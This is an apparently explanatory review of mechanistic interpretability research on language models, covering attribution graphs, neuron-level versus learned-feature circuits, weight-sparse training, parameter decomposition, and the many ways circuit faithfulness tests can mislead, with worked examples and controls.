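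The researchers then suppressed each group in turn. Without the "Texas" group, the model tended to name other capitals, and without the group for naming a capital, it tended to answer "Texas". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected if the model computes the answer in two steps. But the graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to the features for saying "Austin", so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a simple association between the cities.

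Only about 25 percent of prompts yield satisfying insight, according to Knowledge Atlas, a third-party set of notes on Anthropic's work. The well-known graphs are successes that the researchers selected, so they are a poor guide to how well the method would explain a prompt that an auditor cared about. Researchers writing on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, are more optimistic and consider the existing tools imperfect but sufficient for many important questions.

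The largest omission, which circuit-tracer shares, is that fixing the attention weights hides why a head attends where it does. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote the right letter in the right place, and together they promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. Knowledge Atlas adds that graphs are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output.

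Each attribution graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the weights of the cross-layer transcoder directly, since these are the same for every input, but found many strong connections that seem to be interference between features rather than part of any mechanism. They did use the weights to explain how the model adds small numbers.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

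Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because they had been measuring the wrong thing. An MLP block first computes the activations $h$ of its neurons and then mixes them with a matrix to produce its output:

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\, h$$

Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the entries of $m$. Each entry of $h$ comes from one neuron's nonlinear response, which may lead training to align concepts with single neurons. This does not apply to the entries of $m$, because the matrix has already mixed thousands of neurons into each one.

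They tested both on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers". They ranked nodes by estimated effect and kept the top ones. Circuits made from $h$ were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from $m$. With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. With RelP, the two gave circuits of about the same size, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, and the count of 200 treats a neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

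Using neurons requires no second network and introduces no reconstruction error. Verb agreement in templated sentences is a simple behaviour, but the advantage also held when the researchers found the circuit without matched pairs of prompts. They then traced questions like the Dallas one in the chat version of the same model. They found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

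A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Two hundred neurons might be enough to control a verb even if each also had several other functions.

### Are neurons already interpretable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that argues superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. He had helped discover those examples as a co-author of *Zoom In*, which described a car feature that spread into several dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain, as the news site Newsroom America (2026) reports.

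Cammarata argues that neurons usually take on related functions, not arbitrary ones. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, but its history shows the connection. Cammarata also attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's neurons to poor architecture. When he retrained the network with modern improvements but the same size and data, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

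A "neuron pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

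Goodfire followed the essay in November with measurements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9 percent. The researchers also traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use it, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were truly polysemantic.

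AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. After a neuron was ablated, using its description to simulate its strong activations token by token undid 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could at best undo. The simulation result is more impressive because the first test only compares against random text. A vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, could pass that test while missing the neuron's finer distinctions.

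Outside researchers had mixed reactions to the October essay. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Hilton's objection would apply even if Cammarata were right about single neurons, because a model's behaviour depends on how very many of them combine. Cammarata agrees that how they combine remains an open question.

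inneratom-ai (2026) replied to the November paper with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to prevent its loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
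|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when one counts a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, and that ranking all the neurons together would have met the same limit with 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts.

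These figures cover all the neurons needed to predict ordinary text, and they are evidence against the hope that larger models will be simpler to explain in full. They are consistent with a 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, which only has to tell a singular verb from a plural one. They also leave open whether single neurons are readable, since 286,000 neurons could each have a clear meaning.

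Evidence from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons they selected by meaning could steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well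 than trained classifiers.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, conjectures that in well-trained models near their full capacity, concepts overlap in the residual stream but the MLP blocks mostly keep them apart. This would reconcile readable neurons with superposition. Linsefors argues that the stream is under more pressure to compress because it has to carry everything that later layers may need. If the neurons were in superposition too, the interference would create too much noise. The conjecture would also explain why entries of $m$, which go straight into the stream, gave such large circuits in Arora and colleagues' tests.

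What counts as readable also depends on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls Goodfire's work well thought through but notes that such research was originally meant to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so the distribution of prompts matters. An average rise in loss of 2.9 percent could hide a large effect on a few rare inputs, which may be the ones that interest an alignment researcher.

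### Training a model to be readable

All of these methods try to explain a model that its developers trained without regard for readability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has very few connections, which makes it difficult for the model to spread a concept across many neurons.

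They then took 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code, and pruned each model to the smallest circuit that still performed the task well. The pruning mean-ablated every node outside the circuit, where a node could be as small as a single neuron or a single entry that a component reads or writes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task.

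One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP block produce two signals. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network.

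A second circuit closes nested lists in Python, which need two brackets at the end where a flat list needs one. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would cause errors. They did, even in the unpruned model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

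Interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day. Not every node kept a single meaning across all of the training data, beyond the task itself. A pruned circuit can also still give a misleading picture of the whole model.

The larger problem is that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a given number of nonzero weights, models with more total weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, so that the sparse model could serve as a readable stand-in. These results are preliminary, and using a stand-in again raises the question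 of whether it works in the same way as the original.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the model as it is and splits its weights into simpler pieces. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by this matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

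Given the input $(1, 1)$, the layer outputs $(3, 3)$ using only the first piece, since the second maps this input to zero. Given $(1, -1)$, it outputs $(1, -1)$ using only the second piece. If these were the only kinds of input, the layer would contain two separate mechanisms, although both use every entry of the original matrix.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in early 2025, looks for pieces that add up to the original parameters, that are simple, and of which any one input needs only a few. It uses gradients to estimate which pieces an input needs, so it inherits the errors of such estimates, and each piece is as large as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which followed later that year, avoids both problems. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces of the simplest kind, like the two in the example:

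$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A small extra network predicts how important each piece is for an input $x$, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

$$g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training keeps the model's output as steady as possible under these random changes while making the importances as small as it can. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 may take any strength from nothing to full without much effect on the output, which is a stricter test than a single ablation.

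Researchers developed APD and SPD largely on toy models. Goodfire has since applied a successor, VPD, to a language model and found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. Linsefors cites this as evidence against superposition in those blocks, since a block that packed in more mechanisms than it has neurons should also yield more pieces than neurons. The argument depends on VPD having found nearly all the pieces.

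### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Approximation error | Cost | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | none | no extra training | few nodes, but each may do several jobs |
| Neurons | none | no extra training, though a large model has very many to describe | many have a clear main role, but how many is in dispute |
| SAE and transcoder features | large enough to need error nodes | a new dictionary for each model, with up to 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's | single features are often clear, whole graphs often not |
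| Weight-sparse models | none for the sparse model itself | a new and inefficient model | very high on simple tasks |
| Pieces of weights | low if the pieces add up to the original, though the importances are estimates | a separate training run for each model | promising on toy models, with little evidence from large ones |

Attention heads and neurons are parts of the model itself, so using them as units introduces no approximation error. An explanation built from them can still be wrong, because a researcher may mislabel a neuron or omit part of the circuit. Gao and colleagues caution that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstraction rather than the model's own mechanism.

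Neurons now look like the sensible place to start when studying an existing large model, since they take little effort to try and Arora and colleagues found no loss of sparsity on the task they tested. A learned dictionary may still be worth the effort if the concept of interest has no clear neuron. Using both also provides a check, because an intermediate step that appears in both neurons and transcoder features is less likely to be an artefact of either. The step from Dallas to Texas has appeared in neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and in transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but these are different models. A stronger test would be to trace the same prompt through both kinds of unit in one model and check whether the same interventions change the answer.

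## Faithfulness: whether a circuit describes what the model does

Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and still performs the task, but its size and accuracy don't establish that the full model uses the same mechanism. A faithfulness score compares the full model with the network that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. That network may reach the right output in a way the full model does not, and a search through many candidate circuits will favour any that happen to score well.

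Suppose three parts of a model contribute 4, 3 and −3 to a logit difference, for a total of 4. If researchers ablate the last two, the total is still 4, so a circuit containing only the first part gets a perfect faithfulness score, even though each missing part has almost as large an effect. In a model with thousands of parts, a search for circuits can find many such cancellations.

### Circuits that pruning created

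In February 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment and then checked whether the circuits matched the models they came from. The researcher trained small weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. The main result mostly held up. On two tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same task loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, only two of the sparse models did better than the ordinary one.

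One task was to choose the pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo ran home, he". A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough. The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that "is" should follow a male name and "when" a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. It is mildly reassuring that the real task needed fewer nodes, but 30 is still very few, and a reader who saw only the finished circuit could not tell that pruning had assembled it from parts with other functions.

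The circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the models. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. A pruned circuit for the pronoun task kept this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so it attended equally to every token. It still copied the right information because the only value nodes left after pruning were active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens. The full model's value nodes are not limited in this way, so its head has to attend to the name.

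Pruning changed what some nodes represented. In a circuit for a simplified version of the task with Mary and John, one node tracked the gender of the first name and lowered the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation at the last token did not depend on the first name. A node in another circuit separated questions from statements after pruning but not before. Labelling these nodes by their behaviour in the pruned network would therefore misdescribe the full model.

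The most direct test used new prompts. In the simplified names task, the model completes sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", the pronoun that matches the first name. The researcher pruned the model using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 89 percent of these prompts and on 81 percent of prompts with two names of the same gender, where the second rule always fails. The researcher pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender prompts. They had implemented the second rule, which the full model cannot be mainly relying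 on.

Part of the trouble comes from layer normalisation, the rescaling step that also contributes to self-repair. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right token, and the residual stream has a length of 10. After rescaling, the signal is 2/10, or 0.2. A circuit that keeps only four of these nodes has a signal of 0.4 before rescaling, but pruning also removes most of the other content in the stream. If this reduces the length to 2, the rescaled signal is again 0.2, and the circuit seems to explain the full signal with a fifth of the nodes.

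The researcher prevented this by recording the scale factors in the full model and reusing them in the pruned one. In the example, the signal would then be 0.4/10, or 0.04, so pruning would have to keep more nodes. Circuits became much larger at a given loss. In the larger of two models they also did better on same-gender prompts, but in the smaller one they did worse. The researcher suspects luck in the choice of training settings may have affected this comparison. Either way, freezing the scale factors does not completely fix the problem.

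A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that the underlying mistake is to ablate everything outside the circuit at once, and suggested ablating random subsets of it instead, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. In the example with contributions of 4, 3 and −3, ablating only the second part leaves 1 and ablating only the third leaves 7, so the circuit would no longer get a perfect score. In this view, freezing the scale factors would also be unnecessary. An adversary that could pick a new subset for every input might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the researcher proposed making it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. Stochastic parameter decomposition already applies a random version of this test to pieces of weights, but the reply included no results for the pruned circuits.

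The study covers three simple tasks and one pruning method, and its author blames the pruning rather than weight-sparse training. The author guesses that attribution graphs may be less vulnerable, since their pruning does not directly minimise the loss on a task. The choice of ablation may also have contributed. The author used zero ablation because it produced smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' mean ablation, but later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes.

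### One circuit, many scores

Different tests can give the same circuit very different scores, even if nobody has optimised it to score well. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what values to substitute, at which token positions, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to do so inside or outside the circuit. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

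They then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit for the task with Mary and John. The circuit had originally scored 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher |
| Substitute values from single prompts instead of averages | lower, though clearly so only for nodes |
| Ablate every token position, not only those outside the circuit | lower |
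| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the model's did.

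To illustrate the arithmetic behind the last row of the table, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so dividing one by the other gives a score of 100 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Scores for single prompts in GPT-2 small varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can easily occur when the model's own logit difference, the denominator, is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores was also spread out, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

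Some of this variation reflects real differences in what the tests measure. Miller and colleagues show this with one of the compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. The model computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The edge is therefore not part of the circuit when the test replaces its value with one from another input, since nothing changes, but it is when the test sets the value to zero, which destroys the position information. Conmy and colleagues had judged ACDC against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, so it seemed to fail when it used values from other inputs. When judged against the circuit that is correct for the ablation it used, ACDC recovered every edge, as did two other search methods.

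A researcher who wants the circuit to include the machinery that makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all should therefore use zero ablation, while one who wants only the choice between two names should replace activations with their averages over similar prompts. The faithfulness score can be interpreted once the researcher has specified which of these the circuit should explain. A good score does not show that every edge in the circuit is needed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which applies statistical tests to published circuits, reports that removing 20 percent of the edges from two of them hardly affected how well they approximated the model.

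### Testing the whole hypothesis

None of these scores tests researchers' claims about what each part of a circuit represents. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing can test those claims because both start from a complete hypothesis about the computation.

In causal abstraction, researchers write down a small algorithm with named variables and assign each variable its own part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable has the same result as intervening on the activations assigned to it. Let $V$ be a variable and $H_V$ its part of the activations. For inputs $x$ and $x'$, the network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ should agree:

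$$N\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(H_V = H_V(x'))\big) = A\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(V = V(x'))\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", $V$ might record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening list. Here its value is "second". If a researcher replaces this with "first", copied from another sentence, the algorithm will treat "Mary" as the repeated name and answer "John". The network passes the test if copying the corresponding activations makes it answer "John" too.

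Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a circuit by replacing activations in ways that should not affect the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces the method with a network that receives three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), replacing A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) should then make no difference to the output, since the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation could come from any input. The method works back from the output to the inputs, making every replacement that the hypothesis allows, with inputs drawn at random. If average performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

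Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than ablating everything outside a circuit, because it also disturbs the parts inside the circuit in every way that the hypothesis says should make no difference. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method still cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. It checks only whether a part groups the inputs as the hypothesis says. In the earlier translation example, "doctor" and "male" group the sentences identically, so scrubbing the neuron would not show which it represents. The method also requires a lot of computation. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the number of paths to treat separately grows exponentially with the number of layers.

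### More than one explanation

Even strict criteria can accept several incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every possible explanation. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a".

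They ran every subgraph of the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they counted the ways of reading its neurons as logical operations that fit all the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where either would pass the test of causal abstraction. They found 159 with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

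As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

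These totals probably exaggerate the practical problem. Many of the circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter, and a circuit only had to give the right answers to count. Real language models also use each neuron for far more than these networks do. But Méloux and colleagues found no simple rule for selecting one explanation, and even preferring the sparsest circuit did not single one out. They point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters more to an auditor, who needs to know what the model does on untested inputs.

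How many explanations pass also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible translation is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
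2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

If no layer loses information about the input, a flexible enough translation can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm, and write back an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The researchers would then be crediting the network with computation that the translation performs.

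In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear translations for Pythia language models on a version of the task with Mary and John. These translations reached 100 percent accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear translations can only rotate or reflect the activations. In a model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This seems to favour linear translations, though the researchers say they cannot formally justify this intuition. They advise using linear translations when there is reason to think that the model encodes the relevant variables linearly. Without such a reason, researchers must weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled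 way to do this.

### A pathway that opens only during the patch

Linear translations can mislead too, even when they involve a single direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction such that patching along it changes the output as an algorithm predicts. If $h$ is the activation on one input, $h'$ the activation on another and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched activation is

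$$h + \big((h' - h) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were not.

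Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from the input 5 into the input 1. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch converted it into activity in the dormant unit. As a result, the patch wrongly appears to have found where the network stores its input.

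Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass later heads a signal marking which position to avoid. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and those later heads but plays no significant part in the circuit. DAS nevertheless found a direction in this block that seemed to carry the position signal. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name.

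| What the researchers patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, which carries the signal, the three figures are similar. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output, and patching the whole block does not produce the effect. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

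Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed DAS, and they regard such directions as facts about the geometry of the network. They argue first that the test rejects good explanations. In the toy network, patching the third unit correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of this direction, the patch gave only 1.8, a fifth of the change, because they left the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length one in their experiments, and doing so here restores the output to 5. However, rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because in a network with one output, only one direction affects that output. The toy network is therefore a poor place to judge the test. In GPT-2 small, where the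 MLP block's output has 768 dimensions, the test did separate the two cases.

Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a circuit often spreads a signal over several components, so a component that shifts the model's preference by almost half is important even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction might not work for any other fact. This weakens the evidence from factual recall but not from the task with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

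The central disagreement is about what the block contains. It might hold two real signals that normally cancel, in which case the patch would disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues grant that they cannot exclude this, but they find it unlikely. By their argument, nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts of the model should contain such a direction, whatever its weights, and it would be strange if all those blocks took part in the task. The result with random weights supports their view.

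In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally why a part can appear to do more than the whole. They prove that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the toy network, the effects add up exactly because the network is linear. Patching from 5 into 1 changes the output by 4 along the misleading direction, by −4 along its counterpart $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and by 4 along the third unit, for a total of 4.

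DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to select such parts. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged whether a film review was positive, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, making it target the effect the network itself produces, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole activation for comparison. By that standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful somewhat overstates its effect, since patching it scores 140.7 percent and patching the whole activation scores 123.6 percent. The comparison would not catch every case, because the misleading direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect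 as the whole activation.

### Controls

These failures suggest several checks, each suited to a different objection.

| Control | Objection it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on a model with random weights | The method would find structure in anything | The explanation of the trained model may still be wrong |
| Repeat the search on a nonsense task | The search can build a circuit for any rule | The real circuit may be smaller and still unfaithful |
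| Ablate random or adversarial subsets outside the circuit | Omitted parts cancel one another | The parts inside may have the wrong labels |
| Test on prompts that differ from those used in the search | The explanation fits accidents of the original prompts | The model may behave differently on prompts nobody tried |
| Predict the result of an experiment before running it | Researchers fitted the explanation to known results | A different mechanism may give the same prediction |

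Models with random weights are useful for comparison because they have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to identify where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The descriptions of the random models' features could still be accurate, because most of these features responded to one or a few particular tokens, a pattern that is easy to describe and requires no learning. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The usual scores did not reveal this difference, but Heap and colleagues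 found it when they measured it directly.

A commenter on the pruning study objected to this kind of comparison, arguing that you can find something that works as a screw in a large enough pile of scrap metal, but the shape of a real screw can still tell you about its purpose. The objection is fair. Success on a random model or a nonsense task shows that a high score is weak evidence for an explanation of the trained model, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false. The difference between the real result and the control is more informative, so researchers who find that the real pronoun task takes 10 nodes and the nonsense one takes 30 should report both numbers.

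New prompts reveal a flaw in an explanation only if they vary something the flaw depends on. The nonlinear translations that Sutter and colleagues trained did well on test sentences that reused names from training but poorly on sentences with new names, so they had partly memorised the names. Patching the whole MLP block exposed the problem with the direction inside it, but new names did not, because the dormant pathway works for any name. More names or actions would not have helped with the pruned circuits, because the two rules disagree only when both names have the same gender.

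Making a prediction in advance combines several of these checks, because researchers must say what their explanation implies for a case they have not yet seen. Gao and colleagues predicted from their bracket-counting circuit that long lists would cause errors, and the full model made them. If the full model worked like the pruned circuits that choose the opposite of the second name's gender, it would fail when both names are female. But it usually gets those sentences right, which researchers can check with a handful of examples and no access to the model's internals.

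## Specificity: whether a circuit belongs to one behaviour

A circuit can match a model's behaviour on one task and still consist of parts that the model needs for every task, in which case it would explain little about that task in particular. But if a model solves many tasks by combining a small set of shared mechanisms, researchers who understood those mechanisms could explain many behaviours at once. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the pessimistic alternative, in which a model handles every task in its own way. Researchers with a separate circuit for each task would then be no better off than if they had only the model itself.

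### Circuits with parts in common

Merullo and colleagues compared the task with Mary and John to one with quite different sentences. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. They used path patching to find a circuit for each task in GPT-2 Medium, since GPT-2 Small does badly at the colour task. Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78 percent) were in both.

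Both circuits begin with duplicate token and induction heads and end with mover heads. In between, where the other circuit has S-inhibition heads, the colours circuit has heads that signal to the mover heads which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, close to chance for three colours.

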